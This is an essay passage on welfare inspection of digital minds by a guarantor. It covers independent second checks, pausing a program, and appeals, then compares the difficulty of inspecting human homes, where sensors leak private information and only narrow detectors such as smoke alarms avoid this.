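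The design can limit how the guarantor uses the power. If the first inspector answered "yes", a second from an independent team could check before anyone acted. If both agreed, the guarantor could first pause the program, which would stop the suffering without destroying anything. Nobody can pause a beating in a human home while a court considers the evidence. Owners could appeal, and an innocent owner would lose only a few hours of computing to a mistaken pause. If the program were itself a citizen, she would lose those hours of her life, though she might not notice the gap until she checked the time.

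### Would it work in a human home?

Everything that happens to a digital mind already exists as data on the computer that runs it. A software inspector can read that data without new equipment, and deleting the inspector afterwards leaves the computer as it was. Events in a house aren't recorded this way, so an inspector trying to find out whether a man is hitting his wife needs cameras or microphones, which stay in the house after the inspection.

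Sensors can reveal much more than their installers intended. Trask and colleagues mention that detailed readings from a smart electricity meter can show when people are at home, and even which television channel they are watching. A camera that processes its pictures internally and sends out one word a day would be far better than one that streams video to an office. But whoever controls its software could later reprogram it to report something else, and a hacker could watch through it. The family would also have to live with a camera in the bedroom, which may change how they behave whatever it reports.

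Verdicts about wellbeing would also reveal more. If 2% of people are below the floor, a yes-or-no verdict on one person carries about 0.14 bits of information, 12 times as much as the verdict on torture. Because a person's condition tends to last, a run of verdicts would also show roughly when a depression began and ended.

For some dangers, a house can have a detector that detects nothing else. A smoke alarm is a limited-disclosure inspector of this kind, and no government could use one to find dissidents. A pressure mat beside the bed could report that an old man had fallen and not got up. Nothing so simple can detect that a woman has stopped eating because she is depressed, or that her brother is keeping her indoors. To detect these problems, the guarantor would need a general inspector that could see, hear and understand, and a software update alone could change what it looked for.
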